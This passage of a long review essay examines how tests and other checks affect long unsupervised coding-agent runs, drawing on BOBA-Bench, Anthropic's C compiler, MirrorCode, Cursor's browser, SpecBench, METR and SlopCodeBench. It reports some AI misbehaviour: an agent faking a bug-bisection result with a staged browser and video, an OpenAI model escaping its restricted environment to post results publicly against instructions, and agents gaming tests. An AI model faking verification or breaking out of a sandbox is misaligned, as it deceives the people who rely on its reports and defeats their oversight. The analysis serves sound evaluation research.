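In a related experiment with five models, the agent stayed in the conversation where it had made the mistake and repaired 29% to 45% of its misses in one attempt. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after a failed one. The repaired mistakes were probably easier, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit. Starting a new conversation on the same broken project without the message did not help, so the improvement came from the message.

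The held-out tests are an almost perfect check here. If every retry had a fair chance of success, as the formula assumes, nearly every chain would eventually succeed. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from repairs that didn't work. An agent that learns only that something is wrong still has to find a mistake it just missed.

Naming the failing test helps more than repeating the bare message. GPT-5.6 made a repair in 30% of cases after the bare message and in 46% when told which test had failed. With the bare message alone, it needed about three or four rounds to reach 46%, and had reached only 54% after eight. Kimi K3 followed almost the same pattern. Naming the test mattered even more when the repair began in a new conversation, where Opus 5.5 fixed 45% of its misses with the test's name and 17% without it. With the name, Opus 5.5 also broke something else more often, in 12%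 of repairs instead of 7%, because it changed more code.

Occasional false alarms do little harm. In a test on 100 chains, some correct submissions were rejected at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most two points for the two models tested, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Rejecting half removed most of the benefit of having a check. The agents usually changed something in response to a false alarm, but the work still passed afterwards about 98% of the time. False alarms mainly wasted effort, using about a tenth of all model calls at the lower rate and a third at the higher one. They did more harm in new conversations, because the agent had to "repair" working code that it no longer remembered writing.

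Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the tests cost a tenth of a cent per check, compared with $9 to $22 in model charges for a whole chain. The estimate excludes the work of writing the tests, which the projects' developers had already done.

### How far these results reach

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and half of its projects had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. The benchmark measures whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it is readable or does what a user would want. A language model wrote the instructions, and no person has yet reviewed a sample of them. The newest of the ten models tested came out at the end of September 2026, and none is from Google.

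A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to held-out tests in the benchmark that were stricter than the instructions or contradicted them. If such tests also caused the same share of first mistakes, the formula would put the chance of a chain without a mistake at about 47% instead of 40%, and most of the drop from 95% would remain.

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. Chain completion rose from 39% with the first to 67% with the second, and the chance of a first mistake per request fell from about 6% to 3%. An agent with a 3% error rate still gets into trouble on long runs, but later, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that coding agents "cannot be left alone" is too sweeping.

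Cuadron and Gupta found that fuller harnesses did not improve on mini-swe-agent, the very simple one they used, which engineers who run agents every day might blame for the failures. They tested four models on 58 of the chains under Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi, and the results ranged from no change to 29 points worse. When a model failed under both the simple harness and a fuller one, it first failed at the same request about half the time.

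This rules out that any popular harness would solve the problem, but a well-designed one might still help. In all these runs, the agent started each request with its context reset and no handoff notes, so it had only what it could find in the project's files and history. It was also told not to modify tests, so it couldn't maintain them as a developer would. When the tests for earlier requests were left in the project, success on the next request rose by four to five points for the two models with comparable runs.

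Memory may matter even more. In earlier runs, where one conversation continued through all 20 requests, Fable 5 got every request right at its own step in 66% of chains, compared with 36% when each request started a new conversation. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 did 11 to 16 points better with a continuous conversation. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, an agent that remembered request 8 would have been less likely to make the mistake in cleo. A harness that preserves earlier requirements probably prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't reveal the ones the agent still makes.

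### Gorman's case against long unsupervised runs

The software trainer Jason Gorman uses nearly the same arithmetic to argue that reliable long runs are extremely improbable. In *Out-Of-Distribution Checks* (Gorman, 2026), C is the chance that the model gets one interaction right and P is the chance that something catches an error before it spreads. The reliability of a step is

R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P)

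This formula leaves out false alarms and counts every caught error as fixed. With C at 95% and P at 90%, R is 99.5%, almost the same as in the earlier model. An agent can take ln Q / ln R steps, rounded down, before its chance of being entirely right drops below a required level Q. If each step is 99% reliable, the agent can take ten steps when Q is 90%, one when Q is 99%, and none when Q is 99.9%.

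According to Gorman, P can never reach 100%, because automated checks cover only the errors somebody anticipated. People can notice things they didn't expect, so a person has to look at the work regularly. Gorman describes all this as a hypothesis.

In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Gorman says that going from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard. At some point a better check will cost more than the longer run is worth, and Gorman suspects that a person is still involved at that point. The argument draws on experience with software that must not fail, and Gorman gives no figures for the cost of better agent checks.

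The prediction of ten steps doesn't fit the BOBA-Bench results if a step means one interaction with the model, as Gorman defines it. Opus 5.5 made about 216 model calls per chain. At 99% reliability per call, it would complete about 11% of chains without an error, but it completed 56%. GLM-5.3-Flash made 739 calls and would almost never succeed at that reliability, but it completed 41%. This is probably because most errors within a request don't last, since the agent reads the error message when a command fails and tries something else. The arithmetic fits much better when a step is a whole request, because errors that produce no message accumulate across requests.

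In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), Gorman argues that people who say an agent worked alone for days may be sincere but haven't noticed that the result is broken. Gorman calls this "silent failing" and says it usually shows up under mutation testing, where an engineer plants faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them. Gorman concludes that nobody has produced corroborated evidence of a reliable long run.

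BOBA-Bench supports the explanation but not the whole conclusion. Silent misses were common, and an owner who read only the agent's reports would have believed that every chain had succeeded. But all ten models completed the same 46 chains on the first attempt, without help and with tests they had never seen. Unsupervised work over 20 requests can evidently be reliable on some projects, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

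In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the engineer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, running an early GPT-5 model, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several impossible answers, it named a plausible change, said that a test had confirmed it, and supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand only because something felt wrong, and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

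Yet Luu also reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no human review led to much higher quality than any review-based workflow Luu had seen or heard of. This is one engineer's experience, and Luu spent ten years at a company with unusually suitable testing methods, but it weakens Gorman's claim that only people find unexpected errors. Luu favours fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and can find a crash that nobody thought to test for, as it did in the compression library that Claude had proved correct. Somebody still has to define what counts as a failure, which is easier for a crash than for a misunderstood requirement.

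### Silent misses and honest stalls

An agent that can't finish a task can also stop and say so, which is an honest stall. A stall at midnight wastes the rest of the night, but the user knows in the morning where the work stands. After a silent miss, the agent keeps working through those hours and builds on the mistake.

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a harness designed to make a run stall whenever it would otherwise miss its goal unnoticed. A model first converts the user's goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. A scheduler then starts a fresh session for one piece of work at a time. The harness moves to the next step only when the current check has run and passed. If a step keeps failing, the harness ends the run as a stall and records the reason.

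Deng proves that such a harness never reports false success if three conditions hold:

- Soundness: whenever a check passes, the thing it tests for is true.
- Enforcement: the harness can't mark a run as done unless every check along the way has run and passed.
- Coverage: if everything the checks test for is true, the goal has been achieved.

If a run ends as done, enforcement means that all its checks passed, soundness means that what they tested for is true, and coverage means that the goal has been achieved. This proof doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. A check that fails when the work is correct can stall the run, but it can't cause the run to end as done before the goal has been achieved.

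Under the theorem, the remaining difficulties are soundness and coverage. Programmers can ensure enforcement by inspecting the harness, but a test suite that passes incorrect code violates soundness, and a forgotten requirement violates coverage. In early trials, a weak model turned a request for a file named hello.py into checks for "hellopy.py". Another request listed several kinds of dangerous file path that a function had to reject, but the model reduced the list to a single check that the function could raise an error, which one line of code satisfied. The harness falsely reported success both times.

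Deng added an automatic review that compares the plan with the wording of the goal before any work begins. In the main experiment, Deng then ran 70 tasks with three models, five times each. Twenty tasks were small functions with traps, and 50 were bug fixes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in open-source projects. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs. The figure was 8.1% for Reflexion, in which the agent reflects on its failures and tries again, and 25% for StateFlow, which also divides work into steps but doesn't require a check to pass before it reports success.

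Goal-Autopilot had a false success rate of 0.95%, but it solved none of the real bugs, and 928 of its 1,050 runs stalled. In 866 of those, the plan review stopped the run before the agent did anything. The ten-minute limit per run was also short. A harness that rejected every task would have a false success rate of zero, so the 0.95% means little without the number of successes.

Counting only the runs that reported success is more informative. Goal-Autopilot reported success in 90 runs and was wrong in 10 of them (11%), while StateFlow reported it in 556 and was wrong in 263 (47%). StateFlow therefore produced 293 correct results to Goal-Autopilot's 80, and someone with a quick, accurate way to test each result would be better off with StateFlow. Without such a test, the user would have no way to tell which of StateFlow's reported successes were correct.

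## Three long runs and the checks they relied on

The requests in BOBA-Bench were small, and in the main experiment the agents never saw the results of the held-out tests. The best-known long runs of 2026 were much larger, and most gave the agents more feedback. Sixteen agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, guided by existing test suites and an established compiler. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild programs that they can run but whose code they can't read. At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, hundreds of agents built a web browser. The only check the company describes for that project is another model's judgement.

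### The C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux operating system's core, or kernel. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and just under $20,000 in model charges. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust code and can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor.

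Each agent ran in a loop much like the Ralph loop. It chose a task, created a small text file so that the others would leave it alone, worked on its own copy of the project and merged the result into the shared copy. The harness then started a new session with an empty context window. No agent supervised the others. The two-week run was therefore a long series of short sessions. The average session would have lasted less than three hours even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock.

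The loop had no stop condition, and Carlini instructed the agents to keep going until the compiler was perfect. The tests were therefore more for showing each new session what to do next than for ending the run. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent will work on whatever problem the tests define. The tests have to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

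Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and watched for the agents' mistakes to write tests for those too. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests and stricter rules to block changes that broke existing code. Breaking old features was also the most common first mistake in BOBA-Bench.

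The agents worked without a person guiding each session, but Carlini kept improving the test suite in response to their mistakes, so the run was not fully unattended. A suite left unchanged after the first day would presumably have missed some of those mistakes.

The tests also print only a few lines and save the rest to a file, because long logs fill the context window. They put each error on the same line as its cause so that a text search finds both. Agents have no sense of time and may spend hours running tests, so a fast mode runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can tell whether its own change broke something. If a fault affects only one test, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it, but other agents get different samples, and one of those may include that test.

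### How GCC divided up the Linux kernel

At first the work was easy to share. The test suites contained many separate tests, and each agent picked a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent took a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and worked on getting it to compile.

The agents couldn't divide the kernel in this way because it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. The check was accurate, since a kernel that doesn't work is certainly wrong, but it gave every agent the same information.

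Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler that can already build Linux. A C compiler processes a program one file at a time, and another program, the linker, joins the results. One kernel can therefore contain files from two compilers. The new test worked as follows:

1. Choose a random selection of the kernel's files for Claude's compiler, and compile all the others, which are the majority, with GCC.
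2. Join the files and try the resulting kernel.
3. If it works, look for the bug in a different selection.
4. If it fails, the fault lies in the selected files. Compile some of them with GCC instead and try again.
5. Continue until few enough suspects remain for the agent to find and fix the bug.

If one of 1,000 files is at fault and each attempt halves the number of possible files, ten attempts are enough to find it.

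A small example shows why GCC should compile most of the files. Suppose Claude's compiler mishandles 50 of the kernel's files. A kernel built entirely with that compiler always fails, and the failure doesn't reveal which files are responsible. If each file instead has a 2% chance of being compiled with Claude's compiler and GCC compiles the rest, the build will include none of the 50 bad files about 36% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time. Two agents that each find a single bad file have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the same one, so they will usually be working on separate problems.

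Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing combination until only those that cause the failure remain.

This episode supports the argument from checks better than anything else in the project. The agents were stuck before the change and made progress after it, with the same goal and apparently the same model. But this is one engineer's account, with no measurements of how fast the agents worked before and after. GCC showed the agents where to look, much as naming the failing test helped agents repair their mistakes in BOBA-Bench. It didn't make the final verdict on the kernel any more accurate.

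### What the compiler's tests missed

Even with all its optimisations on, the finished compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation turned off. The compiler's own code is reasonable but well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer. Carlini had assigned one agent to the efficiency of the output and another to the design of the code, but the tests in his account check whether programs compile and work, and none sets a target for speed or readability. A speed target would have been easy to add, since a program can time another program, but readability would have needed a judge.

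Other weaknesses remained even though a check exposed them. New features and bug fixes kept breaking old ones, which the automatic tests were meant to catch. The size limit on Linux's startup code is a clearer example, because file size is so easy to check. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60. Opus 4.6 couldn't meet the limit, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but did not fully succeed, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

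Results with earlier models support that conclusion. Carlini has given the whole Claude 4 series the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The tests may also have improved between attempts, so better models may not account for all of the progress.

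The most detailed outside review is *The Claude C Compiler* by Lattner (2026), who created the compiler framework LLVM. Lattner calls the project a milestone and compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem. He therefore expected the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suite, and thought users' bug reports seemed to confirm this. Carlini mentions no held-out tests, so those bug reports are the closest thing to an independent check on the 99% pass rate.

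Lattner also doubts that the agents started from nothing. They had no internet access, but the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM in training, and in Lattner's view it effectively translated large parts of both into Rust. Lattner doesn't object, having learned from GCC as well. But because the model had these examples, the compiler is weak evidence that agents could write programs with no famous predecessor, even with equally good tests.

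### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, published in June 2026, fixes the tests in advance and leaves the agent to work alone, whereas Carlini could adjust the tests while the agents worked. It has 25 target programs, including file utilities, tools for biologists and interpreters for programming languages. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input. Without access to the source code or the internet, it has to write a new program whose output matches the original's exactly.

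The agent can use the original program as a reference when the documentation is incomplete. For example, it can run a command on an empty file to see what happens. It can also run a tool that scores its work on the visible tests, any number of times, without ending the session. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and an average of 34% are held out. Without held-out tests, an agent could pass by storing the expected answers in a table and printing them.

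Epoch AI scores the work in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new program can't call it. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded. ProgramBench, a similar benchmark, relies more on rules. Its instructions, which *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces, forbid agents to look up the source code or build a wrapper around the original program, and warn that an automated judge will disqualify any that do. Epoch AI's approach seems safer, because a judge can miss cheating.

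The run that attracted the most attention lasted 19 days without human intervention, on one of the largest programs, and cost $2,600. Epoch AI mentions the run to show how much it is willing to spend on a task, and doesn't present it as a success. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model has solved any of the large tasks, so this run presumably failed too.

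Claude Opus 4.7 achieved more in a much shorter run. It rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which is roughly 6 to 49 times as long at 40 hours a week. The range is wide because it is an estimate, not the measured time of a person doing the task.

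The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on a rarely used command for editing dates. Most users would probably never notice the failure, but MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree officially remains unsolved. A strict threshold makes sense for a benchmark because it prevents arguments about which failures matter, but it can give a nearly finished program the same result as a useless one. The Decoder reports that unsuccessful attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests.

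Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's overall results. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run achieved a perfect score, and for four more, the best run passed over 99% of the tests. The hardest target was ruff, a tool that finds errors in Python code and formats it. Agents also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for verifying email senders.

The paper also lists pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple, among the programs that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's report that every model failed on the large tasks. Perhaps the paper counts near-perfect results, such as the one for gotree, as successes, while The Decoder's chart counts only perfect ones.

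In the June results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses harder rules, so its scores can't be compared with those in the paper. It leaves out the small programs and gives an agent three attempts at each of 30 tasks. Each attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens, which rules out a 19-day run.

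Every model in MirrorCode had the same tests and reference programs, but some solved far more tasks than others, so the difference came from the models' ability. MirrorCode can't show how much the checks helped, because it includes no runs in which agents worked without the tests or the original program.

### Did the models remember the programs?

All the openly released MirrorCode targets are open-source programs, and the models have probably seen their code in training. An agent that remembers the original needs less help from a check, so its success would be weak evidence of how much the check contributed.

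The researchers screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped. This seems fair. The pattern makes it unlikely that agents were simply reciting code, but a model may remember how a program is organised without being able to reproduce its text, and a screen for memorised text might not detect that.

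Testing on new programs would settle the question more convincingly. The benchmark in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) also tests whether agents can work out what a compiled program does, but it uses programs that experts wrote from scratch to private specifications. These average about 17,000 lines, slightly more than gotree. Few benchmarks use new programs, presumably because writing them takes much more labour than choosing existing ones.

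### Cursor's browser

The engineer Wilson Lin describes Cursor's experiments in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026. In one of them, hundreds of agents worked on a browser at once for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

Most of Lin's account is about coordinating so many agents. At first, all of them had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They held tasks too long, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing without getting much better. Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the work should continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

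Deciding whether to continue doesn't require checking whether the code is right. A judge can correctly conclude that a browser needs more work without noticing that yesterday's change broke its menus. Cursor also tried an "integrator" agent to control quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

Lin doesn't mention a test suite for the browser, although web standards come with good conformance suites, which are large sets of test pages with known correct results. The programmer Simon Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029 and called these suites "the cheat code". Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, notes that Cursor's project included the text of several web standards. The agents could therefore look up what a browser should do, but they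 couldn't use the text alone to test whether their browser displayed a page correctly.

Outsiders soon found problems. When Cursor announced the browser, the project's automatic build and test runs were failing, and the project had no build instructions. Many people doubted that the browser worked at all. Cursor fixed both problems within days, and Willison then built the browser on a Mac and opened a few pages. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated next to one of them. On Willison's blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. The title on the browser tab was garbled.

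Willison found the result very impressive and took the glitches as evidence that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser engine. But anyone who opened Google's home page in the browser could have seen the misplaced plus sign, and anyone who looked at the project could have seen the failing automatic runs. Either the agents had no check that would have caught these faults, or nothing made them act on it. A few screenshots from one person are also weak evidence about the browser's security, its speed or how it renders the millions of pages Willison didn't open.

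### A migration that passed its tests

Cursor's other large run had a better check. Agents converted the company's own editor from Solid to React, two libraries for building user interfaces. The work took more than three weeks, added about 266,000 lines and removed about 193,000. The editor already had a set of automatic checks, and Lin says the new version passed them but "still needs careful review".

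Lin doesn't give the reasons, but some are easy to guess. The checks were probably designed to catch mistakes in small changes by people who knew the code, and a complete conversion can go wrong in ways nobody had thought to test for. Cursor's engineers will also have to maintain the new code, and at 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 13 working weeks to read the added lines alone, roughly four times as long as the agents took to write them.

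In a third, narrower project, an agent rewrote the video rendering in an upcoming Cursor product and made it 25 times faster, and the company merged the code. Lin doesn't describe how the team reviewed it, but a speed increase is easy to measure and the old version was available for comparison.

### Runs with a numerical goal

Later experiments gave agents a number to improve instead of a program to copy. Build Fast with AI's *Fable 5 Closed 82% of the AI Research Gap* (August 2026) reported on a test by the company Prime Intellect that used the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs of up to eight days each.

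The check is about as good as checks get. It is objective, and because it counts steps, it shows even small improvements. Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. After as much as eight days, none of the models had matched what people had achieved over months. A better check would hardly have helped, since the models presumably lacked a good idea or enough time to find one.

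According to OpenAI's account, which Clark quotes, an unreleased OpenAI model found a significant improvement in a nanoGPT challenge. The model had been told to post results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the challenge's rules, which were to post them publicly on GitHub. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment that was supposed to prevent this. The number it was trying to improve measured only the training run, so breaking out did not lower its score.

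### What the comparison can show

| Run | Length | Check during the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks, 16 agents | Test suites, real programs, GCC | Builds Linux; slow output, and bugs outside the tests |
| MirrorCode's gotree | 14 hours, one agent | Original program, visible tests | Passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests |
| Cursor's browser | About a week, hundreds of agents | Judge agent | Opens pages, with visible errors |
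| Cursor's migration | Over three weeks | Existing automatic checks | Passed, but needed careful review |

The runs with the most precise checks produced the most reliable results, as we would expect if precise checks make long runs more reliable. But the cases differ in almost everything else, including the model, the number of agents, the budget and the size of the task. A browser may simply be harder to build than gotree. Projects with good checks also tend to be copies of well-known software, which models have seen in training, so familiarity could produce the same pattern. Carlini and Lin work for companies that sell coding agents, and they could choose which runs to write about.

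Lin's explanation differs from Carlini's. Carlini put most of the effort into tests, while Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Lin adds that the choice of model still matters in very long runs, because GPT-5.2 stayed focused while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Neither tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

Changes within a project are more informative than differences between projects. The GCC method got Carlini's agents making progress again without a better model. But Opus 4.6 compiled programs that Opus 4.5 could not, and the models in MirrorCode scored very differently with identical checks. Both the checks and the model matter, and these cases can't show which matters more. A direct test would give Cursor's agents the same browser project twice, once with a conformance suite and once with only the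 judge agent, and then grade both browsers on pages that neither group had seen.

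## How work can pass its check and still fall short

Cursor's converted editor passed its automatic checks but still needed careful review. Work can pass a check and still fall short in three ways. To illustrate all three, suppose an agent has to write a function that takes a date of birth and returns the person's age, and the check is ten tests with known answers.

- Missed case: the function gives the wrong age for people born on 29 February, and none of the ten tests uses that date.
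- Omitted quality: the function is right for every date, but it contains a nearly identical block of code for each month. The next programmer who changes it will have to make the same change twelve times.
- Gaming the check: the function contains the ten test dates with their expected answers and calculates nothing.

Each problem needs a different remedy. One more test would catch the leap-day error. The owner needs another kind of check to catch the repetition, because the ages are right and no test that compares them would fail. An agent that stores ten answers could store an eleventh, so a new test helps against gaming only if the agent can't see it.

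### Cases the tests miss

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible tests overstate the quality of a program. Agents were given 30 programs to write, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. For each program, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements. The measure is the gap between the pass rates on the two sets of tests.

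One task is to write a database. Its visible tests separately cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and agents often wrote separate code for each operation. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added.

Agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. For every tenfold increase in code size, the 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 28 and refers only to "the gap", without mentioning the percentile. Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

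The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the long ones 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so each test in a long task has to cover almost nine times as much code. The finding therefore shows what happens when a project grows but its number of tests stays about the same. If the tests also had to cover combinations of features, keeping up would take far more than nine times as many, since ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

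Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9. For a C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but had no sign that anything was missing, and help less when the work is too hard.

A test suite can also leave out a whole category of cases. Anthropic's C compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features, but it also accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a test suite that contained only valid programs.

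They call the entire gap "reward hacking", which overstates how much of it is gaming. When they inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. Most of the faulty programs mishandled unusual inputs or had features that didn't work together, and a careless programmer could have written them in good faith.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Many of the qualities that checks omit concern the people who maintain the code. In open-source projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR has twice compared maintainers' merge decisions with test results.

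METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that fixing work that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, a third of the time for the whole task.

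Those four cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and METR's own staff judged them. In the second, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The pull requests addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects.

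METR mixed in 47 human contributions that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores after this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the work that passes the tests.

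The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, rather than for style, so the 24 points include missed cases as well as omitted qualities. The tests rarely rejected acceptable work. In a small sample of work that had failed them, maintainers would have accepted a solution for one problem out of 27. Such mistaken rejections may be more common elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from a pull request can be too strict, because their author wrote them for one particular change and not for every valid solution.

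The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises the work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Senior SWE-bench, a benchmark by the data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic score and a stricter "tasteful" score that also covers style and design preferences, assessed partly by a judging model. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks by the basic standard but only 15.9% by the stricter one, while Fable 5 solved 46.5% and 29.1%. A buyer who looked only at the basic scores would therefore choose GPT-5.5, whose work more often needs rewriting.

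Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* later ranked Opus 5.5 first on the stricter score with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. Better models may not explain all of this rise. Fable 5's score went from 29.1% to 34.7% between two July posts, the second by Snorkel AI (2026), so the scoring or the runs probably changed.

### Code that gets harder to extend

The structure of code may matter even if no person will ever work on it, because agents have to extend it too, and an awkward structure could slow them down or cause mistakes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to study this, with 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent writes a first version, then has to extend its own code to meet new requirements given in a fresh conversation.

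One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent sees only the specification and its examples, not the tests or later requirements.

A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests and those of every earlier checkpoint. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints didn't count, and 66.8% when only the tests of core behaviour counted. Its typical program therefore did the main job and failed on details. These scores are much lower than those in BOBA-Bench, probably in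 part because the agents in SlopCodeBench have to work out how to handle unusual cases that the specification doesn't mention.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two qualities that the tests ignore. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion describes how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function, which goes up by one with each simple decision such as an "if". Each function gets a weight:

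weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 50%. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%.

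For comparison, they applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. The table adds newer models from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, using each model's run with the highest share of solved checkpoints.

| Code | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 human projects (average) | – | 34% | 19% |
| Agents in the original study (average) | – | 68% | 44% |
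| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.8% | 70% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 47% | 24% |

Agent code in the original study was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and twice as eroded. Erosion rose over time in 77% of agent runs, compared with 53% of the human projects. The verbosity figure is somewhat unfair to agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based the wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem, but the agents' programs grew from nothing in three to eight steps, whereas many of the human projects presumably had a settled structure already.

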